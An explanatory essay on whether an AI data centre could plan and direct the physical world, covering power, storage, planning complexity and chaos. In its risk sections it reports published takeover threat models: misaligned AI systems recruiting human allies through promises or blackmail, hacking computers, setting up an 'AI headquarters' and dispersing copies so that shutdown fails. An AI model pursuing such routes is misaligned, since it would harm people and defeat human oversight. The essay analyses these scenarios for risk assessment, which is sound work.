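# Could a single data centre plan and direct the physical world?

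## What does it mean for a data centre to plan and direct the physical world?

A data centre is a site with buildings full of computer chips and the power and cooling the chips need. AI companies train and run their systems at these sites. Some researchers expect AI systems to go beyond answering questions and writing software to designing machines, steering robots and telling workers what to build, until the systems direct much of the physical economy. How much they could direct depends on physics, economics and engineering as well as on how clever they become.

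Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now heads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, described the idea plainly on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that publishes long interviews about AI risk. The host, Luisa Rodriguez, says they recorded the episode on 9 September 2025. Kokotajlo asked listeners to picture Tesla's humanoid robot Optimus connected to a data centre that runs superintelligences, AI systems far better than the best humans at almost every kind of thinking. The superintelligences would control the robot's arms to weld one part, screw in another and move on to the next job. Early on, they would also hire people and coach workers who know nothing about construction through each step by phone.

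Kokotajlo expects AI companies to automate AI research before other kinds of work, so superintelligence would arrive while most people still did their jobs much as they do today. Only then would the outside world limit the systems, and whatever their goals, they would benefit from "physical actuators", devices that turn a command into movement. He thinks they would learn to operate robots very quickly, but that making enough robots, perhaps in converted car factories, would take longer. He said that if one to five companies each ran one to three top systems, with a million copies of each, about ten minds would decide almost everything. He gave a 10% to 20% chance that AI in general would progress much more slowly. In a second interview, in July 2026, he still thought superintelligence was probably only a few years away, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change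 the ending* (2026).

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes something similar, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The system would outdo a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and could do whatever a person can do from a keyboard, including ordering materials and giving people directions. It would work alone for days or weeks. It would have no body, but could operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Its owner could run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, although the response time of the physical world may slow them down. In biology, for example, he imagines the system running a laboratory as a senior scientist does, by telling graduate students which experiments to perform. Amodei rejects the idea that such a system would transform the world within days,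 and lists limits on it such as missing data and the fixed pace of living cells.

Neither picture requires a single site, although his phrase uses the singular "datacenter". Copies of a system can run at many sites, and a company that owns the system will usually spread them. The single site is still the useful case to study, because its limits are easier to work out when there is one power supply, one set of cables to the outside and a definite number of chips.

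### Three claims that need separate evidence

"Directing the physical world" can mean at least three things, and they differ enormously in difficulty.

The most demanding meaning is *exact control*, in which the system determines the position and condition of every object. A world state is a description of how things stand at one moment, at a chosen level of detail. The finer the detail, the more the system has to measure, store, predict and control. Neither Kokotajlo nor Amodei claims this. Amodei denies part of it, since he expects even an incredibly powerful AI to forecast chaotic systems, where tiny differences at the start grow exponentially, only marginally further ahead than people and computers can today. Exact control matters here mainly because loose talk of "controlling the world" suggests it, and because someone who has refuted it may think they have also refuted the weaker claims.

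*Running an economy* means directing production, transport, repair and supply day by day. Much of this needs only a coarse description that keeps the quantities a plan depends on. A planner who supplies bakeries needs to know how many tonnes of flour the warehouse holds, but not the position of every grain. The task is difficult because the planner has to deal with an enormous number of goods, machines and local mishaps, and has to do so continually, since people eat every day and pumps keep breaking. Kokotajlo's remark that whoever controls all the AIs "does not need humans" is a claim about running an economy, because it presupposes an automated industry that can supply and repair itself.

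*Decisive influence* means steering enough events to reach a position where nobody else can stop the system. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei asked readers to imagine a country of 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel laureate or statesman, appearing somewhere in the world around 2027. He judged that such a country, if it chose to, would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world", either militarily or through influence and control. That condition is important to him because he disputes that AI systems will inevitably, or even probably, want power.

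In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky reached a similar conclusion without assuming superintelligence. He supposed an AI that could do roughly what a remote worker can, and used published estimates of the computing power needed to train and run it. From these, he calculated that the computing power used to train the system could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each, which he puts at 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The number depends on a forecast about a system that did not exist when he wrote, so its rough scale is more informative than the exact figure.

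In control-engineering terms, exact control requires bringing the world to one chosen state. Running an economy requires keeping thousands of quantities within tolerable bounds for as long as anyone depends on them. Decisive influence requires reaching any one of many favourable positions once. Karnofsky's examples of how AI systems could gain such influence include trading on financial markets, recruiting human allies by promises or blackmail, and breaking into computers. A system could do all of these without measuring or modelling most of the world.

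Evidence for one claim may therefore be of little use in judging another. The chaos of the weather is a serious obstacle to a system's exact control of the world but hardly affects its ability to blackmail people. Skill at breaking into computers is a reason to worry about influence, but it would not keep a steelworks supplied with spare parts. A system can gain decisive influence before it is able to run an economy, but that influence may not last long without this ability. After disabling its human opponents, the system would still need electricity that week and replacement chips within some years, so it would have to keep people working or already have the machines to replace them.

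### From sensing to correction

Planning means choosing a sequence of actions expected to reach a goal. Execution means carrying out that plan with machines, materials and people, which involves more steps. A robot welding two steel plates under remote direction illustrates each of them.

| Link | What happens in the weld | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | A camera on the arm records the joint | Worksite |
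| Modelling | The AI system estimates where the plates lie and how wide the gap is | Data centre |
| Planning | It chooses a path and a speed for the torch | Data centre |
| Command | It sends instructions for the motors | From the data centre, over a network, to the worksite |
| Physical action | The motors move the torch and the metal melts | Worksite |
| Correction | The camera shows the weld drifting to one side, and the system changes the next instruction | Measurement at the worksite, comparison in the data centre |

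Engineers call this loop feedback control. The system measures the result of each action and uses it to correct the next one. Kokotajlo's worker with a phone is part of the same loop. The phone's camera captures the result, the worker's hands carry out the action, and the instruction "No, not there, the other way" is the correction.

With feedback, the planner has to predict much less. The system does not have to calculate in advance how the plates will warp in the heat if it can measure the warping and adjust. But at every step it needs a working sensor in the right place and an actuator that responds in time. Where there is no sensor, the system relies on an old description and cannot detect errors in it.

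Modelling, planning and comparing happen inside the data centre, so more or better chips improve those steps directly. The cameras, motors, steel, lorries and workers are outside. Better computation can make better use of them and design better equipment, but somebody or something still has to build that equipment, which means repeating the same loop in a factory. Engineers can also move the boundary by putting a small computer in the robot to handle quick corrections, so that the data centre supplies only the broader plan.

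### What a large data centre consists of

The research institute Epoch AI tracks these sites through satellite images, permits and company disclosures. It defines a single AI data centre as one or more buildings that are near each other, usually within 10 kilometres, share an owner or operator, and run hardware specialised for AI.

The chips sit in racks, metal cabinets a little over two metres tall. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes a standard rack from the chip maker Nvidia, which holds 72 processors and draws more than 100 kilowatts, as much as about 100 American homes. A rack in an ordinary data centre commonly draws a tenth of that. Fast internal links let many chips work on one problem. Amazon, for instance, joins four servers of 16 chips each into one unit, and joins those units into larger clusters.

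Nearly all the electricity becomes heat, and at this density fans cannot remove it. Operators pump liquid through metal plates fixed to the chips. The liquid passes its heat to water, and large chillers outside the building release the heat into the air. The power comes from the public grid, on-site gas turbines or both, usually with diesel generators as backup.

Cables connect the site to everything else. Epoch's researchers calculate that a signal travelling at two-thirds of the speed of light covers the 2,500 kilometres from Texas to New York in 12.5 milliseconds and reaches Tokyo in about 50. A language model needs around ten seconds to write a thousand words, so the distance hardly matters for most present uses. It matters more for a self-driving car. Latency, the delay between sensing something and receiving a command in response, includes the signal's travel time in both directions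 and the computing time.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put New Carlisle in Indiana first in November. Amazon owns the site and Anthropic uses it. Epoch estimates that the site's computing hardware can draw about 1,037 megawatts, while the city of San Diego uses about 800 on average. Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX and led the ranking in September, was second with about 946 megawatts. The order is uncertain because Epoch expects about four in five of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, and the two sites differ by much less than that. Colossus 2 was ahead by computing capacity, with the equivalent of 1.11 million Nvidia H100 chips against 818,000, and another, undated edition of Epoch's list also puts it first by power.

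These sites also grow quickly. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that New Carlisle had seven buildings and nearly 500,000 chips in October 2025, with 23 more buildings planned. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a public utility, connected Colossus 2 to its grid around the start of December 2026 (Skidmore, 2026, *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX's 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center*). Musk said the connection would add almost a gigawatt, but the utility did not confirm the figure. Even so, no single site dominates. New Carlisle has about 7% of the combined capacity of the 96 sites that Epoch covers.

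### Why the answer matters for catastrophic risk

Researchers call an AI system misaligned if it pursues goals its developers did not intend. The harm such a system could do depends partly on how much of the chain from planning to physical action it can carry out without willing human help.

Amodei regards the system's lack of a body as the best counterargument to his own warning, and he gives two replies. The system could take over existing machines, such as self-driving cars, and speed up the building of new ones. It might also manage without them, since people already do plenty of work for someone they have never met. The second reply is more troubling in the near term because the system would need no new robots. A technician or lorry driver can refuse an order from a hostile machine only if they know, or at least suspect, where the order comes from.

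A system that thinks a hundred times faster than its opponents has that advantage only on the links of the chain inside the data centre. If its plan requires new factories, other people can notice and object during construction. They have much less time to do so if the plan relies on bank accounts, software and persuasion.

People could also shut the data centre down. A gigawatt site is hard to hide, because it takes thousands of workers to build and its cooling equipment shows up in satellite images. It also needs a steady supply of electricity or gas that others can cut off. Karnofsky accepts that if the intentions of hostile AI systems became obvious, people could attack or shut down the few places that held most of the servers. In his scenario, the systems therefore first acquire what he calls an "AI headquarters", property that human allies officially own and where the systems can safely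 run servers and factories. He also expects that companies will by then have spread AI throughout the economy for commercial reasons, so shutting down one site would leave most copies running.

That makes the off switch less effective, but the system still depends on people. Wherever the copies run, they need power, repairs and eventually new chips, all of which people currently supply. Self-sufficient AI, with enough automated industry to maintain and copy itself without human labour, would no longer be vulnerable to people refusing to work. Without that industry, a hostile system would have to keep many people working by paying, deceiving or threatening them.

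## How much of the world's state can a computer store and search?

A planner needs a description of the world and has to compare possible courses of action. A data centre could store a useful description of the Earth's whole surface, but it could not record every molecule in a single droplet of water.

### The exact state of a gram of water

Entropy gives a way to count the information that exact control would require. The molecules in a glass of water can be arranged in an enormous number of ways, W, without any change in the temperature or pressure that a person would measure. The water's entropy is S = k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. One bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question, can halve the number of possible arrangements, which corresponds to an entropy of k ln 2. Dividing a substance's entropy by k ln 2 therefore gives the average number of bits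 needed to identify the molecules' actual arrangement. This number is finite because quantum mechanics limits how finely two arrangements can differ.

Liquid water at room temperature has an entropy of about 70 joules per mole per kelvin. A mole is 6.02 × 10²³ molecules, so this is about 12 bits per molecule. One gram contains 3.3 × 10²² molecules, so describing its exact state takes about 4 × 10²³ bits.

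Fifty thousand hard drives of 20 terabytes each can hold an exabyte, or 10¹⁸ bytes. With perfect compression, that is enough to store the exact state of about 20 micrograms of water, a droplet a third of a millimetre across. A plain list of every molecule's position and motion would take more space. A site with a thousand times as much storage could store the state of one large raindrop.

The record would also go out of date at once. Neighbouring water molecules break and re-form the bonds between them within about 200 femtoseconds (2 × 10⁻¹³ seconds). No instrument can measure all the molecules in a droplet in that time, and small measurement errors would grow afterwards.

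### A coarse description of the whole Earth

The exabyte can describe much more of the world if the description leaves out the molecules. The Earth's surface, including the oceans, covers about 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres, so one kilobyte for every square metre comes to about half an exabyte. A kilobyte can hold 250 numbers of ordinary precision, which is enough to record the height of the ground, the moisture in the soil, what stands or grows there and the date of the last check. A film of water one millimetre deep over the same square metre weighs a kilogram, and recording its exact state would take 4 × 10²⁶ bits, compared with the 8,000 bits in a kilobyte.

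| What the computer stores | Level of detail | Exabytes |
|---|---|---|
| One gram of water | Exact state | About 50,000 |
| 20 micrograms of water | Exact state | 1 |
| The Earth's surface | One kilobyte per square metre | 0.5 |
| 8 billion people | One megabyte each | 0.008 |

A sensible planner would store more data about some places than others. Most of the open ocean needs very little, while a chemical plant, with its pipes, valves and inspection records, needs far more than a kilobyte per square metre. The total leaves plenty of room for this variation.

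A coarse description works because large systems often follow simple laws in which most of the detail cancels out. The physicist Dan Roberts, in *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion*, uses the example of the gas in a room. Nobody can follow its roughly 10²⁵ molecules individually, but physicists can derive from their average behaviour how the pressure rises with the temperature. An engineer who runs a boiler works with pressure, temperature and a few other quantities.

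The engineer also needs to know about any hairline crack in the boiler wall, and a description that gives only pressure and temperature leaves this out. Inspecting the wall and recording its cracks adds a few kilobytes, and there is no point in recording its atoms. But someone has to know in advance that cracks matter, and deciding what to record is harder than finding space to store it.

Collecting the data for the map is also harder than storing it. If every kilobyte changed once a day, the data centre would have to receive about 47 terabits each second, which a modest bundle of optical fibres can carry. But somebody would have to install and maintain the sensors, and sensors can't record much of what a planner needs to know because it is in people's heads.

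### How much computing a gigawatt can buy

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, proposed that erasing a bit must release a minimum amount of heat. Erasure takes a memory cell that could be in either of two states and forces it into one. This lowers the cell's entropy, so the cell must give off enough heat to raise the entropy of its surroundings by at least as much. The minimum is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature.

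A site using a gigawatt to erase bits at this limit could erase about 3.5 × 10²⁹ per second. Present chips are far less efficient. One Nvidia H100 performs about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At the ratio of computing capacity to power that Epoch AI estimates for Colossus 2, a gigawatt supports roughly 1.2 × 10²¹ operations per second, so each operation uses about 300 million times Landauer's minimum for one bit. This comparison overstates the room for improvement, because a single multiplication involves many bits. If each operation erased a thousand bits, it would use about 300,000 times the minimum.

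Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle use less energy than the limit, but nobody has built a large reversible computer. Computers that do erase information can reach the limit only by erasing very slowly, and fast hardware has to use more energy.

Even ideal conventional hardware would not make exact control feasible. A gigawatt site working at Landauer's limit could track less than a fifth of a microgram of water, because it would have to overwrite its description of the water every 200 femtoseconds as the bonds change. Today's chips are enough for the coarse map of the Earth. They could perform more than 2,000 operations per second on every byte of it, if the memory could deliver the data that fast.

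Physicists have also calculated limits for any computer made of matter. Hans-Joachim Bremermann used the energy contained in mass and quantum uncertainty to calculate a limit of about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second per kilogram. Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, derived limits on speed and memory from the speed of light, the quantum scale and the strength of gravity. *Ultimate Intelligence Part II* (2015) gives his results for one kilogram in round numbers as 10⁵¹ operations per second on 10³¹ bits, assuming all the mass turns into energy.

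These bounds have no practical effect on a data centre. One kilogram at Lloyd's limit would outperform a present gigawatt site by a factor of about 10³⁰, and would have enough memory for the exact state of about 25 tonnes of water. Lloyd warns that engineers may never reach such limits. Power, cooling and the supply of chips will stop a site from growing long before fundamental physics does. Roberts notes that about 10³⁷ of today's AI servers in one place would collapse into a black hole under their own gravity. This rules out an infinitely powerful machine, but he thinks it probably does not matter for AI as a technology.

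### The cost of searching for a plan

Besides storing a description of the world, the planner has to find actions that lead from the present state to the goal. If it has ten options at each of 30 steps, there are 10³⁰ possible sequences. If checking a sequence took a single operation, a gigawatt site with present chips would need more than 25 years to try them all. At a more realistic thousand operations per sequence, it would need more than 25,000 years.

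Better hardware helps little, because each extra step in a plan multiplies the work by ten. Chips 300 million times as efficient as today's would let the site exhaustively search plans only eight or nine steps longer.

Dividing the problem helps far more. Suppose the planner can split the goal into five subgoals of six steps each, and nothing it does for one affects the others. Each subgoal then has 10⁶ sequences, for a total of 5 × 10⁶. At a thousand operations per sequence, one H100 running at full speed could check them all in about five microseconds.

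Splitting a plan into subgoals saves the most searching when the planner already knows the subgoals and they don't interfere with one another. Finding unknown subgoals may require a long search. Subgoals also interfere in practice, for example when five building crews share one crane. The planner can sometimes deal with this by fixing the shared part first. If it tried a hundred timetables for the crane and solved all five subproblems afresh for each, it would check 5 × 10⁸ sequences, far fewer than 10³⁰. But if almost everything depends on almost everything else, the saving disappears.

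### What complexity theory proves about planning

Computer scientists use a simplified setting, *classical planning*, to study how planning gets harder as problems grow. It assumes that the world has a finite number of states, the planner knows the starting state completely, every action has one certain result, and nothing changes unless the planner acts (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024, *Introduction to AI Planning*). In the paper's example, a person wants to leave home with the keys. The situation is described by whether the person is inside, has the keys and has locked the door. Each can be true or false, so there are 2³, or eight, states. A valid plan is to take the keys, unlock the door and leave.

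A world described by n true-or-false facts has 2ⁿ possible states, so 300 facts give more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. The number of possible actions also grows quickly. Aiello and Georgievski describe a transport problem with 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations, in which the action "load" alone has 45 million versions, one for each combination of truck, container and location.

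In 1994 Tom Bylander proved that deciding whether a classical planning problem has a solution is *PSPACE-complete*. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, for example with its square or cube, though the running time may grow far faster. "Complete" means that the problem is among the hardest in the class, because a computer can efficiently translate every other problem in PSPACE into it. A fast method for all classical planning problems would therefore solve every problem in PSPACE quickly. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

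Some plans are also too long to carry out, even when a computer can easily calculate any single step. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 64 discs, the shortest solution takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ moves, which is more than any machine will ever carry out.

Planning becomes harder still under *partial observation*, where the planner's sensors reveal only some of the facts. In the extreme case, the planner has no sensors and does not know the starting state, so its plan must work for every state it might be in. Ten unknown facts give 1,024 possible states, but about 10³⁰⁸ different sets of states that the planner might have to consider. Haslum and Jonsson (1999) and Rintanen (2004) showed that deciding whether a plan exists is then EXPSPACE-complete. *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial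 and Cooperative Environments* (2018) builds on this result. EXPSPACE allows memory to grow exponentially with the size of the problem, and it provably contains problems outside PSPACE. A general method for partial observation must also handle sensors that report nothing, so the general problem is at least this hard.

Feedback control relies on observation, but a classical planner observes nothing once it has started. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) explains that it doesn't need to, because it knows the starting state and can predict every result perfectly. No real planner can do that. A system that observes as it goes can instead plan for the most likely situation, take a few steps and then plan again. This avoids preparing for every possible observation in advance, but the system can no longer guarantee that its first steps won't lead to a dead end.

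### Does this prevent an AI from planning the world?

These theorems do not prove that an AI system could never plan on a worldwide scale. The writer Gwern Branwen examines a related argument in his essay *Complexity no Bar to AI*. He cites versions of it from Ramez Naam, who argued that most real problems become disproportionately harder as they grow, so a sudden explosion of machine intelligence is unlikely, and from Nathan Myhrvold, who expected hard problems to keep people in work.

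Branwen fills in the missing steps of the argument that computational complexity limits the best planner's advantage, and he considers each premise doubtful or false. According to the argument, most tasks that matter belong to hard complexity classes, and anyone can solve such tasks only when they are small. The best planner would therefore handle only slightly larger problems than its rivals, earn only slightly greater rewards and change little in the long run. This conclusion follows if every premise is true.

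His most important objection is that the theorems concern methods that must solve every instance exactly, including the worst. A haulier only has to solve the instances that occur in haulage, and can accept a route slightly longer than the shortest. In the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a set of cities, the worst cases are intractable. Yet researchers have solved an instance with 85,900 cities exactly, and by 2007 had found a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world within 0.05% of the optimum.

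Planning offers similar examples. A 2012 paper by Rintanen, quoted in Branwen's essay, describes a planner that solved a satellite problem with 989,250 actions and 5,185 state variables, which is about 10¹⁵⁶⁰ states if each variable has two values. The search took 14.5 seconds, not counting the time to translate the problem into logical formulas. Rintanen calls such instances extreme, and most of the ones he solved were much smaller. According to *Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators* (2011), Bylander attributed the gap between theory and practice to methods tailored to a particular domain. Some kinds of problem are also provably easier. A computer can quickly decide whether a plan exists if no action makes a true fact false or requires a fact to be false.

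General-purpose AI models have begun to do well on planning too. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) created 360 new tasks in eight domains from a planning competition and checked every plan with a separate program. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, while the best conventional planner solved 234 with half an hour and eight gibibytes of memory per task. GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, solved none. Gemini still solved 231 when the researchers replaced all meaningful names with random strings, although it recognised some of the domains despite the change.

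The same experiments show how a planner can avoid a search. When the task was to rearrange stacks of blocks, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks. This method can add unnecessary moves, but it takes hardly any search. In a domain about lifts, GPT-5 produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps. Even with only two options per step, there would be more than 10⁵⁰⁰ sequences of that length, so the model cannot have found the plan by trying them.

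These results are weaker evidence about the physical world than about the theorem, because every task came with a complete and correct description and every action worked. Even so, Gemini failed on almost a third of the tasks. On the rover domain it solved 16 of 45, while one conventional planner solved 34. Corrêa and colleagues counted any valid plan as a success, and they say that conventional planners remain clearly ahead when the task is to find the shortest plan. The language models also used far more energy. Still, PSPACE-completeness did not prevent plans with hundreds of steps, and a system that directed factories could use a conventional planner whenever that worked better.

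Branwen's reply about raw speed is less convincing. He argues that faster code and specialised hardware can gain several orders of magnitude, enough to handle problems several times as large. That is true if the work grows with the square or cube of the problem's size. But in an exhaustive search with ten options per step, each extra step multiplies the work by ten, so a thousandfold speedup adds only three steps. The case against the complexity argument therefore depends mainly on approximation and on the structure of real problems.

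He also disputes that a slightly better planner gets only slightly better results. By the rating formula, the leading chess program of 2016 would have scored about 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak and won about 99.8% of five-game matches. He quotes the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who points out that robots could defeat humanity without solving every hard problem efficiently, because better rules of thumb than ours would be enough. This is a strong point about decisive influence but much less relevant to running an economy, because a planner that is better than every rival may still fail to feed a city.

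Part of the complexity argument still holds. Branwen concludes that complexity classes show at most that "neither humans nor AIs are omnipotent". *10 quick takes about AGI*, a forum post, goes too far in denying that complexity theory has any practical bearing on the limits of AI or of people, because some problems seem to be hard in nearly every instance, and cryptographers choose them for that reason. A cipher with a 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible keys. Even at Landauer's limit, with one erased bit per guess, a gigawatt site would need about 10⁴⁰ years to try them all. An attacker would do better to steal the key, and Branwen notes that intelligence agencies often get around encryption this way.

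A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Complexity no bar to AI* reasonably suggests that complexity is a decent guide to difficulty, especially the complexity of finding an approximate answer in an average case. Nobody has a theorem about this for most industrial planning problems, so the only way to find out how hard they are is to try solving them at the size needed in practice.

### What a plan has to specify

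A plan can omit most of an object's physical detail. An engineer's drawing of a steel shaft might specify a length of 100 millimetres and a diameter of 20, give or take a hundredth of a millimetre, and any arrangement of atoms that meets the drawing is acceptable. Such a shaft weighs about 250 grams, and its exact state would take about 10²⁵ bits to record. Specifying a diameter of up to 100 millimetres to the nearest hundredth of a millimetre takes about 13 bits. A complicated part with a hundred such dimensions needs fewer than 1,500 bits, plus a reference to a standard grade of steel.

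Larger plans also consist mostly of constraints, such as the heaviest load a crane may lift or the number of days concrete must harden before it bears weight, and tolerances, the amounts by which a result may differ from the target. The planner can leave the details within those bounds to the machines and workers on site.

Tolerances also reduce the search. One factory can make bolts and another can make nuts without consulting each other, because a standard specifies the thread closely enough for any bolt to fit any nut. The standard splits one problem into two nearly independent ones, the same kind of division that reduced 10³⁰ sequences to five million.

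Tighter tolerances cost more. Makers of advanced chips have to control some layers to within a nanometre or less, which requires filtered air, vibration-proof floors and some of the most precise machines in the world. Even they specify the thickness of a layer and the width of a line, not the position of each atom. A planner with more storage could describe the layer in finer detail, but it would still need the machines to make it.

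## How far ahead can the physical world be predicted?

An engineer can choose a plan's tolerances, but not how the world will behave while machines and workers carry it out. No planner, however intelligent, can foresee every storm and breakdown months ahead in a chaotic system. One that could would seldom need to correct its plans. Researchers disagree about how much this unpredictability limits what a planner can achieve.

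### The pinball argument

Jeffrey Heninger (2023), writing for AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI may develop, models a pinball machine as a flat, frictionless table with three round disks at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Each disk has a radius R of 2 centimetres, and the gap L between any two disks is 5 centimetres. The ball moves at a constant speed and loses no energy when it bounces. The player launches it once and wants it to stay between the disks for as long as possible.

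Two balls launched in the same direction, on paths a tiny distance d apart, hit the disk at points where its surface faces slightly different ways, because the disk is round. The surface directions differ by an angle of at least d/R, and the bounce doubles this angle. When the balls have crossed the gap to the next disk, they are at least 2Ld/R apart. With Heninger's measurements, 2L/R is 5, so every bounce multiplies the distance between the balls by at least five.

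Twelve bounces multiply the difference between two balls' starting positions by 5¹², or about 244 million, so a difference of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, roughly the diameter of an atom, grows to 2.4 centimetres. This is more than the radius of a disk, so if one ball hits the next disk in the centre, the other misses it. Heninger concludes that nobody can predict the ball's path for more than 12 bounces. More computing power would not help, because the geometry can be solved with a ruler and compass, but the observer doesn't know the starting position precisely enough.

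ChaosBook, an online graduate textbook that uses the same three-disk game, gives the general rule. If errors grow exponentially at a rate λ, an initial error δ reaches the largest error the planner can accept, Δ, after a time

t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

For the pinball, λ is ln 5, or about 1.6, per bounce. Better measurement extends the prediction only logarithmically, so making the initial error a thousand times smaller adds just ln 1000 / ln 5, or about 4.3 bounces.

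| Error in the starting position | Bounces until the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 1.9 |
| 1 micrometre | 6.2 |
| 1 nanometre | 10.4 |
| 0.1 nanometres (an atom) | 11.9 |

Heninger stops at the size of an atom because he thinks Heisenberg's uncertainty principle forbids a more precise start. Under this principle, the more exactly a launcher fixes the ball's position, the less exactly it can fix the velocity. But for something as heavy as a pinball, this limit is far smaller than an atom. An 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second could in principle start with an error of about 10⁻¹⁷ metres, which would allow about 22 bounces. Rough surfaces and the vibration of the disks' atoms would probably spoil the prediction sooner. His figure of 12 is therefore not a strict physical limit, but a start ten million times more precise adds only ten bounces.

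Outside influences also spoil predictions. *The Structure of Opacity* cites a calculation by the physicist Michael Berry that the gravity of a single electron at the edge of the observable universe makes a box of gas unpredictable after about 50 molecular collisions. The paper adds that the gravity of people standing near the table makes ideal billiard balls unpredictable after six or seven collisions.

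How much chaos matters to a plan depends on how quickly errors grow compared with how long the plan takes. The solar system is also chaotic, as ChaosBook points out, but astronomers can easily track the planets from year to year because the errors take millions of years to become large. A planner can therefore rely on predictions of where the planets will be, but has to treat the pinball's path as random.

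### The limit of weather forecasts

The weather lies between these extremes. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, put the limit of useful simulations at about ten days. Beyond that, a forecaster does better by looking up the usual weather for that place and time of year. Short-range forecasts have improved steadily, and the trend looks linear to Heninger and Johnson. They guess that forecasters have used exponentially more computing power on a problem that gets exponentially harder with each extra day.

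Some of the remaining error comes from imperfect instruments and models, which people or AI systems can improve. But the atmosphere itself also seems to limit how far ahead weather can be predicted. In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig describe how a tiny disturbance added to a conventional simulation grows quickly where warm air rises and condensing water releases heat. The disturbance then spreads, and after about two weeks it affects even the largest weather patterns. If these simulations are right, better technology could extend forecasts of day-to-day weather by several days but not by several months.

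The meteorologist Edward Lorenz suspected that the atmosphere might be even harder to predict than a pinball. In his 1963 model, a forecaster can predict as far ahead as they like if they make the initial error small enough. Physics Today's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* quotes a later paper in which he proposed that forecasts of some fluids would fail after a fixed time, however small the initial error was. These fluids have many scales of motion, from small eddies to large storms.

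The reason is that small eddies change faster than large ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that measuring the air every 100 kilometres allows a five-day forecast. Measuring it every 50 kilometres might add two and a half days, and every 25 kilometres another day and a quarter. If each halving of the distance kept adding half as much time as the one before, the forecast would never reach beyond ten days, however fine the measurements became. With the pinball, by contrast, each thousandfold improvement adds the same 4.3 bounces.

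Machine-learned weather models do not remove this limit. Developers train them on records of past weather to predict how present conditions will evolve, which avoids the long supercomputer calculations of conventional forecasting. Eos' *AI meets its match the butterfly effect* describes a study by Selz and Craig which found that AI failed to reproduce the growth of tiny fluctuations. Such a model may still forecast next week well, because the errors in today's measurements are far larger than those fluctuations. But it is a poor guide to how far ahead the weather can be predicted, because if tiny errors do not grow in the model as they do in the air, the weather will look more predictable than it is. Anyone who claims to forecast beyond two weeks has to support the claim by comparing forecasts with the weather that followed.

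### Does a limit on prediction limit skill?

Heninger and Johnson conclude that chaos puts a provable limit on some abilities. They define superintelligence as something with unlimited cognitive ability, computing power and memory that still obeys the laws of physics, so any limit they find also applies to weaker systems. A companion page, AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), compares three games. People already play noughts and crosses almost perfectly, so greater intelligence brings no advantage. It brings a large advantage in chess, where computers have beaten the best humans since 1997. The advantage is small in pinball, because nobody can plan a move that depends on more than a few bounces.

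The page applies this to a story that sometimes comes up in discussions of AI risk. An AI confined to a computer says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice. This sets off a chain of events that nobody else could follow and that ends with factories building weapons against humanity. AI Impacts is right to call this ridiculous, because the plan would depend on weather, traffic and many people's moods, with no correction along the way. AI Impacts also acknowledges that few people's worries depend on the story.

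Heninger and Johnson qualify their conclusion by noting that in fairly simple chaotic systems, the statistics of the motion remain predictable even when the motion itself does not. For example, nobody can say whether it will rain in Glasgow on a given day next year, but anyone with past records can estimate the number of wet days, which is what a reservoir designer needs. Heninger and Johnson think a superintelligence could be better at predicting such statistics than people are. They also list exceptions, in which the statistics may drift unpredictably or the system may settle into one of several quite different patterns depending on how it starts.

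Critics have sharply disputed the pinball argument, mostly its inference from how well a player can predict the ball to how well they can play. Heninger claims that a player who cannot predict what will happen cannot plan to do consistently well. But his 12 bounces describe a ball that nobody touches after the launch, and real players have flippers. Heninger himself explains that professionals catch the ball on a flipper, send it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flipper, and keep it away from the part of the board where its motion is chaotic. His critics point out that the number 12 has no bearing on how many points such a player can score, because the professional would play the same way if the ball were predictable for 120 bounces.

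This criticism is correct, and AI Impacts largely accepts it. It says an AI could outplay people at pinball by reacting faster or by avoiding the most chaotic parts of the board.

The professional's method also works outside games. A planner can choose plans that don't depend on anything unpredictable. A shipping company does not know what the Atlantic will be like in three weeks, so it allows spare days in the timetable, loads extra fuel and changes course when a storm appears on the five-day forecast. A superintelligence could plan the crossing in the same way, without predicting individual waves. The spare days and fuel cost money, and a planner with better forecasts would need less of both. For most of an economy, chaos only adds costs like these, which forecasting can reduce but not remove.

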